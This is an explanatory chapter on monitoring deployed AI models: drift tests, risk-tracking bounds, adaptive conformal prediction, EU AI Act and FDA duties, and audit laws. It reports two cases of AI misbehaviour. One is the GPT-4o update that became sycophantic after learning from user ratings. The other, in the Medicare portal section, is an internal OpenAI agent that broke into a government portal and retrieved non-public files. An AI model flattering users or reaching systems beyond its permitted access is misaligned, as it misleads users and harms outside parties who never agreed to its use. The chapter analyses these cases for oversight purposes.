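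The A/B test had a more basic weakness. People often enjoy agreement, so asking whether they liked the answers would tend to reward the fault that OpenAI needed to find. The test also couldn't detect harm to people outside the conversation, such as a relative of a user whose anger the model had encouraged.

### The cost and risk of field tests

Tests with real people cost more than benchmarks and are harder to repeat. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that organisations must choose between large benchmarks that reveal little about actual use and detailed local pilots that are small and hard to compare. They are developing a shared facility in which large panels of people would use commercial systems for realistic tasks. This could spread the cost among many organisations and make the results easier to compare.

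Some of these tests are more affordable than they may seem. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more, but a company that plans to offer medical advice to millions of people could easily afford a similar study.

The risk to participants is a more serious objection. Schwartz and Waters propose substitute tasks that would measure dangerous uses without exposing people to harm, much as Bean and colleagues used written scenarios. But a safer substitute may be less like the real situation. A participant who reads about chest pain isn't frightened, and may describe the symptoms more calmly than a patient would. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic conditions only after a system succeeds with scenarios, which seems sensible.

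Someone eventually has to be the first to use the system in real conditions. Suppose a medical assistant doubles the chance of a certain harm from 1% to 2%. A randomised test would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and about 23 more people would be harmed in the group using the assistant than in the comparison group. If the company instead released the assistant to a million people without a test, it would harm 10,000 more people, and without a comparison group nobody might recognise the cause. A pilot with 200 people in each group would harm fewer people but would probably miss the problem, so participants would face the risk while the company learned very little.

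By these numbers, a properly sized test is better than an untested release, but that doesn't justify exposing people without their agreement. Volunteers can consent for themselves, but they may be more enthusiastic or skilled than later users, which would make the results less representative. Other people bear risks without having volunteered, like the woman killed in Tempe in 2018 while crossing a road that Uber was using for a field test. In a hospital pilot, nurses use the alert model, but patients bear most of the consequences of its mistakes.

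For the alert model, the hospital can reduce the risk considerably by keeping its existing checks during the first stages. Nurses would continue their normal rounds and treat an alert as a reason for an extra visit. This may make the model's benefit look smaller, because the rounds will catch some of the same patients. But if the hospital cuts the rounds when it introduces the pager, it will be testing two changes on its patients and won't know which one caused a bad result.

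## Monitoring a deployed model and deciding when to change it

Once the alert model runs on every ward, the hospital no longer has a comparison group, and its patients, staff and equipment keep changing. It then has to rely on post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring a system and its effects once it is in use. The earliest available measurements are usually the least useful for judging whether the model still works.

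### What a deployer can watch

| Signal | Example on the ward | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, missing laboratory results | Minutes | They can change without harm, or stay the same while the right prediction changes. |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged | Minutes | A rise may mean sicker patients or a faulty model. |
| Outcomes | Which patients deteriorated | Two days or more | The alerts themselves change them. |
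| Complaints | A nurse objects to useless pages | Hours to months | They come from people who are unhappy and know where to complain. |
| Incidents | A patient collapses without an alert | Days to years | They are rare, and people mostly report the dramatic ones. |

Outcomes are the most direct evidence of how well a model is working, but they can arrive too late to prevent much of the harm. Baier and Dragiev, in *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a payment company whose model decides, within a few hundred milliseconds, whether an online shopper may pay after delivery. The company may wait weeks to learn whether the shopper paid. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day and waits six weeks, a fault can affect 420,000 decisions before the first results arrive. Those first results also look too good, because prompt payers appear in the records before the others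 can be counted as defaulters.

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive on time. When nurses act on alerts and prevent deterioration, a smaller share of alerts appears correct, so a hospital that monitored only this share might switch off a model that was working.

### Tests for input drift

Because outcomes come so late, Baier and Dragiev monitor the inputs. At regular intervals, their system uses the earth mover's distance to compare each input's distribution over the last $n$ requests with its distribution in the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, an operator investigates. This works well for technical faults, such as another team's software starting to send prices in cents instead of euros.

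Choosing $n$ means balancing false alarms against slow detection. In a simulation with windows of 10, 100 and 1,000 requests, the smallest window produced large distances even when nothing had changed, because ten values are a poor sample of a distribution. The largest window avoided this but was slow to reveal a fall in an input's average from 100 to 90. Daily cycles can also cause false alarms. The number of payments per hour varies over the day, so Baier and Dragiev compare a 2 p.m. reading only with training data from the same time of day.

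A statistical test for drift can also detect changes that don't matter. Suppose the average age of the hospital's patients rises by half a year, which is too small a change to matter, and ages have a standard deviation of 20 years. With 1,000 earlier and 1,000 recent patients, the difference is about half a standard error, and a test would probably miss it. With 40,000 of each, the same difference is about 3.5 standard errors, and almost any test would detect it.

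The opposite failure, missing a real change, is more dangerous. In a concept shift, such as when a new drug halves patients' risk, the inputs may stay the same, so an input test raises no alarm. Baier and Dragiev acknowledge that testing one input at a time can also miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose half the patients have a fast pulse, the other half have low blood pressure, and nobody has both. If one half later has both and the other half has neither, each input has the same distribution as before, but half the ward is much sicker. Testing pairs of inputs would detect this, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs to test.

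### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the hospital tests for a change every day at the usual 5% level, which means a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79,$$

or 79%. If the hospital tests 20 inputs separately, it should expect about 30 false alarms a month. Tests that reuse last week's data are not independent, which usually lowers the 79% but still leaves it well above 5%. Staff who investigate this many false alarms will eventually stop investigating, as nurses do with a pager.

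Dividing the 5% among the 30 tests allows about 0.17% for each. This correction works for a month, but a deployer who monitors for years has to keep shrinking each test's share, and the tests become slow to detect real changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) compared corrections of this kind with a method designed for continuous monitoring. The corrected tests gave looser bounds at every sample size in the comparison.

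### Tracking the risk itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas also change what the test looks for. They call a shift harmful only if it raises the model's risk, meaning its average loss, by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ that the deployer sets in advance. Their method uses two bounds. $U$ is an upper bound on the risk before release, calculated from held-out cases. $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average risk from release until time $t$, which the deployer recalculates as outcomes arrive. The method raises an alarm when

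$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

A deployer can check $L_t$ after every case and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This is because $L_t$ is valid at all times simultaneously, whereas an ordinary confidence bound is valid only at one time chosen in advance. The guarantee requires independent cases and losses with a known limit, but the cases can come from different distributions.

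In their simulations with 1,000 held-out cases, $U$ was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. If the same margin applied to the alert model, which has a measured error of 5% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would go off once the hospital could be confident that the error had passed 12.5%.

They tried the method on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they tested, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although people would probably find it the easiest to ignore. On photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently set off an alarm. An input test could have detected the milder distortions too, leading someone to investigate a model that still worked well enough.

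The older a model is, the longer its average risk since release takes to reflect a change. Suppose the alert model errs on 5% of cases for 300 days and then on 15%. Even with perfect measurement, the average since release doesn't exceed 10% until another 300 days have passed. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test every day and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the first one takes at least 1,000 days on average, but it will happen eventually.

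### Few labels, or none

Tracking risk requires true outcomes, or labels, for at least some cases. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues extend the method to deployers who have no labels. Their version estimates the model's error on each case and raises an alarm if significantly more cases than before have an estimated error above a threshold.

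No label-free method can detect every harmful shift. When the new drug changes patients' outcomes but not their readings, the monitor receives the same data as before. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that label-free guarantees depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration.

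Their own method combines a few true labels with many artificial ones from a second model. Suppose a language model judges 1,500 chatbot answers and finds errors in 8% of them. Experts check another 100 answers and find errors in 12, while the judge finds errors in only 9. The judge's rate on these 100 is 3 percentage points too low, so the estimated error rate is 8% + 3% = 11%. This correction makes the estimate right on average, no matter how bad the judge is. A better judge makes the estimate less noisy, which allows an earlier alarm.

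Zhang and colleagues tested a new monitoring method on a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 without. The model's average error passed the allowed limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the true labels. In a similar test with images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

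The delay after the limit fell modestly, from about 250 steps to 220, and the model still gave roughly 3,500 more answers in that time. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and requiring a lower chance would have made the delays longer. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, it may be better to spend the money on more expert checks.

### Predictions that widen when they miss

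A deployer can also respond to a shift by making the predictions less precise. Suppose a model predicts how many beds a hospital will need tomorrow. If 90% of its past predictions were off by at most 8 beds, and it now predicts 60, the hospital can plan for 52 to 68. This method, called conformal prediction, gives a range that contains the true number about 90% of the time if the order of the days makes no difference, a condition that fails when the data change.

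Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after each result. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the hospital wants, $\alpha_t$ the share the method aims for on day $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ 1 if the range misses that day and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

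The long-run guarantee holds without any assumption about the data because $\alpha_t$ can never move far outside the interval from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next day can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next day must be a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. Each surplus miss moves $\alpha_t$ by $\gamma$, so if $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, the total number of misses can differ from the target by at most $(0.9 + 0.005)/0.005 = 181$.

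Over 10,000 days, this means 1,000 misses, give or take 181. But over the first 1,000 days, the guarantee allows up to 281 misses, when the hospital wanted 100. Performance can be much better than the guarantee. Gibbs and Candès predicted how much the prices of 12 stocks would vary, and measured coverage over two-year periods. The adaptive method did well on all 12, whereas fixed ranges failed badly on some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

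A larger step size adapts faster but makes the ranges jump around. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that part of this instability is unavoidable. Perfect 90% ranges would miss 1,000 times in 10,000 days on average, but chance gives that count a standard deviation of 30. Over a million days, the standard deviation is 300. A method that always keeps the count within a fixed distance of its expected value therefore has to make some ranges too wide or too narrow to offset chance, even when nothing is changing.

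They prove that this penalty becomes significant when the limit grows more slowly than the square root of the number of days. In that case, they use ordinary conformal prediction and override it only when the count is about to exceed the limit. Other variants address how quickly the method adapts. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes the need to know the size of the shift in advance, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to adapt faster while keeping the long-run guarantee.

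None of these guarantees ensures that the ranges are useful. A hospital could reach 90% coverage by predicting "between zero and a million beds" on nine days out of ten and giving an empty range on the tenth. Deployers should therefore monitor the width of the ranges as well as the misses.

### What practitioners find missing

All of these methods assume that somebody collects the right data and responds to the alarm. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examined how far this is true for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their report, NIST AI 800-4, appeared in March 2026 and draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It puts attendance at over 250, although the figures it lists for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which on the hospital ward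 might look like this:

- Functionality: the model still predicts deterioration accurately.
- Operations: the pages reach the nurses without delay.
- Human factors: nurses understand the alerts and respond sensibly.
- Security: nobody can tamper with the records to change a score.
- Compliance: the hospital follows the relevant laws and its own rules.
- Large-scale impacts: the system benefits patients and society as a whole.

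Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. Participants were particularly concerned about feedback between people and AI systems. For example, a nurse who has used the pager for a year may write shorter notes, which give the model less information. Monitoring the model and the nurse separately could miss this.

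Responsibility for monitoring is also unsettled. The company that built the alert model knows when it changes the software, the hospital knows what happened to the patients, and a cloud provider may hold the logs. Commercial secrecy or privacy law may prevent them from combining this information. An organisation can't see how its employees use AI through personal accounts. A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers set during training) for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

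Rao and colleagues also report a lack of trusted standards, reliable labels and qualified staff. This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how often each problem causes harm. They collected opinions and didn't test any monitoring method.

### Harm that an average hides

Suppose the alert model's error rate for a group that makes up 2% of patients rises from 5% to 30%. The overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point, so a monitor with a tolerance of 5 points won't raise an alarm. Monitoring the group separately would help, but it would be slow. If the hospital admits 100 patients a day, it needs about 100 days to collect 200 cases from the group, and the margin of error is then still about 6 points. If it monitors 50 groups and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, each group's test can have only a 0.1% chance of one, which delays alarms further.

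A single complaint can reveal this kind of problem sooner. If a nurse notices that the pager never goes off for dialysis patients, the hospital can check those patients' records the same day. Complaints can also expose failures that nobody thought to measure. They can come from people who never appear in the model's data, such as a relative who watches a patient overnight because she no longer trusts the alerts.

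The number of complaints is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Suppose the model harms 1,000 people in one group, of whom 1% complain, and 200 in another, of whom 10% complain. The hospital receives 10 complaints from the first group and 20 from the second. Rao and colleagues report that people may not complain if it takes too much effort or they don't know they can, and that the users who answer pop-up surveys are mostly unhappy ones. Workshop participants also said that current incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

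Complaints are better for finding problems than for measuring them. After a few complaints about how a model handles dialysis patients, a hospital can review a random sample of those patients, including ones nobody complained about. This requires a record of who is on dialysis. For more sensitive characteristics, the hospital may have no such record, for good privacy reasons.

### Keep, retrain, roll back or withdraw

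The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If prices suddenly arrive in cents, the company should fix the data. A model retrained on prices in cents would fail again when the other team corrected its software. If a heatwave has filled the ward with unusual patients, it may be best to keep the model and add staff until the weather changes.

Retraining is appropriate when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed lastingly and the hospital has enough new outcomes to train the model on. The hospital also needs to check whether the model's own alerts caused the change, because retraining may then undo a benefit of the alerts, or the model may keep changing each time it is retrained.

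If the trouble began with an update, the quickest remedy is usually to roll back to the previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. A rollback works only if the organisation has kept the old version in working order. It doesn't help if the trouble comes from a change in the world, because the old version will be even more out of date.

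If no available version is good enough, the remaining option is to withdraw the model. This is safe only if people can still do the work without it. A hospital can switch off the pager immediately if it kept its nurses' regular rounds, but otherwise it needs to find and train staff first. The monitoring plan should therefore include the decision to keep a fallback and the error rate that would trigger its use.

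Before replacing a model, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same recent patients. Suppose they agree on 940 of 1,000 cases, and on the other 60 the new version is right 40 times and the old one 20 times. The new version's error rate is 2 points lower, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Testing each version on a separate sample of 1,000 patients would usually give weaker evidence. If the error rates were 11% and 9%, for example, chance would produce a gap of 2 points or more about 14% of the time. The hospital should also examine the 20 cases that only the old version got right. If 15 of those patients are on dialysis, the update would harm dialysis patients even though it improves average accuracy.

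### How much past data to use

Retraining raises the question of how far back the data should go. The same question arises in monitoring, for example if a hospital wants to know the current average of some quantity from daily observations, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the last $n$ days reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the true value drifts by $d$ a day, however, the average describes the situation about $n/2$ days ago, so it lags behind by about $dn/2$. The total is

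$$\frac{dn}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is smallest when $n = d^{-2/3}$. For a drift of 0.001 a day, the best window is 100 days, with a lag of 0.05 and noise of 0.10. For a drift of 0.008, it is 25 days, with a lag of 0.10 and noise of 0.20. (Minimising the average squared error instead gives about 126 and 31 days.)

So if the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window shrinks from 100 days to 25, and the total error still doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. A hospital that kept the 100-day window would have an error of 0.50. Using a 25-day window at the slower drift would be a milder mistake, with an error of about 0.21.

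The hospital doesn't know the drift rate in advance, and the rate may change during the long period needed to estimate it accurately. A short window helps the model keep up with outside changes, but when the model itself shifts the data, training on all past data can stop the model and its data from swinging back and forth. A deployer that faces both kinds of shift therefore can't choose a window from the drift rate alone.

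### Continual learning or frozen versions

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards for their actions, should never stop learning. Developers usually train such a system, freeze it for release, and retrain it when its performance declines. Behdin and colleagues consider this wasteful if the system still receives rewards after release and its environment is too complex to learn fully in advance. The environment will change because of outside events and the system's own actions, new situations will come up, and people will want different things from it. They accept that a frozen program is fine for checkers, because a program has already solved that game.

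One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a version, collect users' responses and are ready to train the next one within about two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that this led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

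In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning which driver to send to each passenger. It increased revenue by more than $30 million a year and shortened waiting times. Lyft tested the system extensively before the global rollout, and its developers acknowledged that an algorithm that can update itself is hard to trust.

Both settings suit continual learning because feedback comes quickly and a bad code suggestion or a slow pickup seldom does lasting damage. Neither result shows whether learning continuously works better than retraining every week, which would be easier to supervise.

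The argument for frozen versions is that people can test a model only if it stays the same throughout the test. A silent trial of the alert model in the earlier example might take nine months. A system that updated every two hours would go through about 3,300 versions during the trial, and a result for the first would be weak evidence about the last. If one update in a thousand were seriously faulty, the system would receive about four such updates a year. After an accident, investigators would also need to work out exactly which version was running.

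The reward signal is an even bigger concern. Behdin and colleagues count users' engagement and acceptance as rewards, but the GPT-4o update became sycophantic partly because it learned from users' ratings. A system that learned continuously from such ratings could gradually become sycophantic too, without any single release at which testers might object.

Freezing a model also has drawbacks. The hospital admission model near Perth performed worse than versions that the researchers retrained every three or six months. For the alert model, a sensible compromise might be to freeze the model itself but let the hospital adjust its threshold or calibration within limits the hospital has already tested. New versions could follow on a schedule, after a silent comparison with the old one and any approval that regulators require. Updates would be slower, but speed matters less here than in code completion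 because the outcomes that could guide an update arrive slowly.

### When some users want the old version back

Even a well-tested update can help most users and harm others. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who relied on the older model's warmer manner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it in February 2026.

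An average can hide this kind of loss. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 1 point for 95% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%. The average rises by 0.45 points, so the update would do better in an A/B test. Tests of mathematics or coding wouldn't reveal the loss either if those users valued the model for its tone.

The protests revealed the problem quickly, but they can't show how many people were worse off, because users who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to write. They also don't show whether the users who missed GPT-4o were better off with it. GPT-4o's April update had been sycophantic, and someone can miss an agreeable assistant that gave them bad advice. Others may have lost a tool that suited their work.

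Keeping both versions available for a while gives people time to adapt and lets the company see who stays with the old one and why, but the company has to pay to run and monitor two models. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for subscribers, free users who had relied on it just as much still had to accept the change.

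## Who decides, who is heard and who must be told

Whoever controls a model decides what happens to it, and other people have a say only where a law, a contract or public pressure gives them one. For example, the free users who lost access to GPT-4o had no vote on the decision and nobody to appeal to.

### What each party can change and what it can't see

The developer of the hospital alert model can retrain it. The hospital can change the threshold or the nurses' rounds, and a regulator can order either of them to stop. Patients can do none of this, and the people who can fix a fault often can't see it.

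Suppose 50 hospitals use the alert model and it works badly for dialysis patients. At each hospital, a sound model would miss a collapse in this group about once every five years, but this one misses about one a year. A hospital that sees one missed collapse can't conclude much, because even a sound model would miss at least one in about 18% of years. But 50 missed collapses in a year across all the hospitals, when a sound model would miss about 10, would clearly show a problem. The developer or a regulator could add up the cases, but only if the hospitals report them. A patient's family knows about the collapse, but may not know that the hospital uses a model, let alone that it gave no alert.

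### The EU AI Act's duties and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest attempt to require that this information be shared. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a product that already needs an outside safety check or a safety component of one. The alert model would probably qualify as a medical device.

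| Duty | Trigger | What has to happen | Who is told | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops (Article 15) | A high-risk system keeps learning after release | The developer limits the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs | Nobody directly; it goes in the technical file | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer monitoring (Article 26) | An organisation uses a high-risk system | It follows the instructions, monitors the system, and suspends use if it finds a serious risk | The developer and the authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
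| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | A public body, or one of certain private ones, first uses a system on the sensitive list | It describes who could be harmed, how, and where they can complain | The authority | December 2027 |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | A developer sells a high-risk system | It collects and analyses performance data for as long as the system is in use | The developer itself; authorities can inspect the plan | In practice, as above |
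| Serious incidents (Article 73) | A system leads to death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | The developer reports it, normally within 15 days | The authority | In practice, as above |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as the alert model. It did not postpone the monitoring and incident rules, which are in a different chapter. But those rules apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems start on the later dates, so the monitoring and incident rules probably have little effect before then.

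The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the Act's most direct rule on model-caused shift. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. The rule fits a bank's credit model that retrains itself on defaults it helped to cause better than it fits a frozen alert model, which has stopped learning even though nurses' responses keep changing its data.

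A more general sentence in the same article requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It might cover the frozen model, but it gives no measure of how much resilience is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards could supply a measure, and the delay in writing them was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules.

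The hospital would have to monitor the model under Article 26, but it probably wouldn't have to assess the effect on patients' rights, because Article 27 covers systems on the sensitive list, not medical devices as such. It would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, but six months of logs isn't enough to compare one winter with the next.

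According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, developers' monitoring should include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This might help a developer discover that two websites are driving each other's predictions up. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first developers need one.

The incident rules suit accidents better than slow decline. If the share of correct alerts falls gradually, no single day has an incident to report, even though nurses may have stopped answering the pager. When an incident does occur, the developer normally has 15 days from learning of it to report it, and two days in the most urgent cases, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance. The authority must then act within seven days, under the European Commission's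 *Article 73*. That article also set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the Commission issued a draft on 26 September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

Under the Omnibus, when a company builds a system such as a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, incident reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which passes them to the national authority. Medical devices and other regulated products are among the exceptions. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and appoint outside experts and auditors. If a national authority asks it to investigate, it has up to four months to say whether it will.

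### An old design can stay exempt

The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new rules start. According to the Omnibus, this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a developer sells the alert model to one hospital before August 2028, it can sell the same design to other hospitals in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

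This rule is reasonable for a machine whose behaviour depends only on its design, but it suits prediction models poorly because they can become less accurate when the mix of patients changes. The exemption also gives the developer a reason to leave the design alone. It isn't obvious whether retraining on newer patients counts as a significant change, so a cautious developer might put off an update that patients need.

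The Omnibus makes it easier to look for harm to small groups. Since July 2026, deployers can use sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. The text gives cases where outputs influence future inputs as a particular reason for this. But the deployer can't share the data, so if the hospital finds a problem, it can't send the developer the records needed to study it, though it could presumably still send error rates. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which makes it harder to check a year later whether the bias has come back. The rule also doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

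### Agreeing on an update in advance

Under US law, a significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer that retrains its model every few months would have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed predetermined change control plans, and the FDA published final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024. In a plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

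Suppose the alert model's plan allows yearly retraining on newer patients, with the same inputs and purpose. Each new version must flag at least 80% of deteriorating patients and at most 10% of the others. The percentage of deteriorating patients it flags also can't be 5 or more points lower than the old version's in any listed group, including dialysis patients.

The developer tests a new version on 4,000 recent stays. The patient deteriorated in 400 of them. The new version catches 336 of the 400, or 84%, compared with 320 for the old version, and leaves 91% of the other patients unflagged. But among 40 dialysis patients who deteriorated, it misses six that the old version caught and catches two that the old version missed, so it catches 28 instead of 32, a drop of 10 percentage points. The developer can't release this version under the plan. It can improve the version, keep the old one,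 or submit a new application.

With so few dialysis patients, a split at least as uneven as six to two would arise by chance about 29% of the time, so the rule may have blocked a harmless update. The rule is still useful because the developer accepted it before seeing the results. Afterwards, the developer would have had an obvious reason to dismiss the result for dialysis patients as chance.

A plan governs changes to the model, so it does little about changes to the ward. If the 4,000 test patients come from wards where nurses acted on the old alerts, the plan can also let through a version that undoes the benefit of those alerts. A better protocol would include some wards without alerts. The developer and the FDA settle all this between themselves, and patients have no formal role.

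The EU has a similar provision for systems that keep learning. A change that the developer set out in the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

### What audit laws require

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and a tool that picks unsuitable people from every group can still have equal ratios.

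*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The number of violations is unknown, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that reads the definition narrowly can decide that its tool is exempt and publish nothing, and a job applicant can't tell whether that employer is breaking the law.

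Independent audits of the most capable models have met more resistance. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by whether people used them in high-risk settings. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, asks large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require an audit.

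Newsom's objection has some merit, since the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. But auditing each setting would miss dangers that arise at the developer before the model is deployed.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

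The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff read the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

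OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A legal deadline for notification would have shortened only the second period. Under the EU's 15-day deadline, for example, the email would have gone out by 27 August. The first period depended on how soon anyone checked what the agents had done, and nobody on the Australian side noticed.

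### Duties to someone who never agreed

Services Australia had not bought the agent, tested it or accepted any terms of use. In that respect it was more like the villagers below the glacier than a hospital or a patient. If the portal had belonged to an EU government, few of the duties above would have helped that government.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, according to the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory. An internal agent would probably be exempt. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, which could arguably include a run that reaches live government websites, but the provision was written for developers who test a product on purpose. Researching public spending isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so the rules on monitoring, impact assessment and serious incidents would not apply even after release.

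Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but to the AI Office rather than to the owner of the portal. California's SB 53 also requires reports to a state office, and its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach like this one would probably not qualify. Laws on data breaches usually place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, but in this case a different company knew about the breach and that organisation did not.

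A duty that covered this case would require a developer to tell the owner directly once it learns that its system has entered someone else's computers without permission. The duty would apply whatever the system was for and whether or not it was on the market. It would also need a contact point where someone reads messages at once. A company reviewing billions of runs might find thousands of minor intrusions and flood that contact point with reports. Graded deadlines could deal with this, as they do for the EU's incident reports.

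Embedded outside evaluators could shorten the longer delay. They would work inside the developer with continuing access to its internal models and logs, whereas an annual auditor sees only a sample or a finished product. An evaluator who could read the June runs might have found the breach before August. How much this protects an outsider depends on whom the contract allows evaluators to tell. If they may report only to the company, it still decides when Services Australia hears about the breach. Allowing them to warn the victim or a regulator directly would reduce the company's control over the timing, but would also give it more reason to restrict what they can see.

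The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027, Information Age reports.

### Records that follow a system over time

A regulator or auditor reviewing a model a year after release needs to know what the developer was trying to achieve and what has changed since, but most documentation describes a model at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues (2022) proposed *Reward Reports*, in which the developer records what the system optimises, which effects it expects, who is affected and what would prompt a review. The developer adds an entry whenever the system or its purpose changes. For the GPT-4o update, the developer would have recorded that thumbs-up ratings had become part of the reward and which side effects it expected. A later reader could compare this expectation with the sycophancy that followed.

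*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a log of what stakeholders said and what the developers did about it. The log starts with a description of the data, the model and its measured performance. Each record then describes whom the developers consulted, why, and what they showed them, followed by the feedback they received, the updates they considered and the effect of the one they chose. A final summary describes the system after all the updates.

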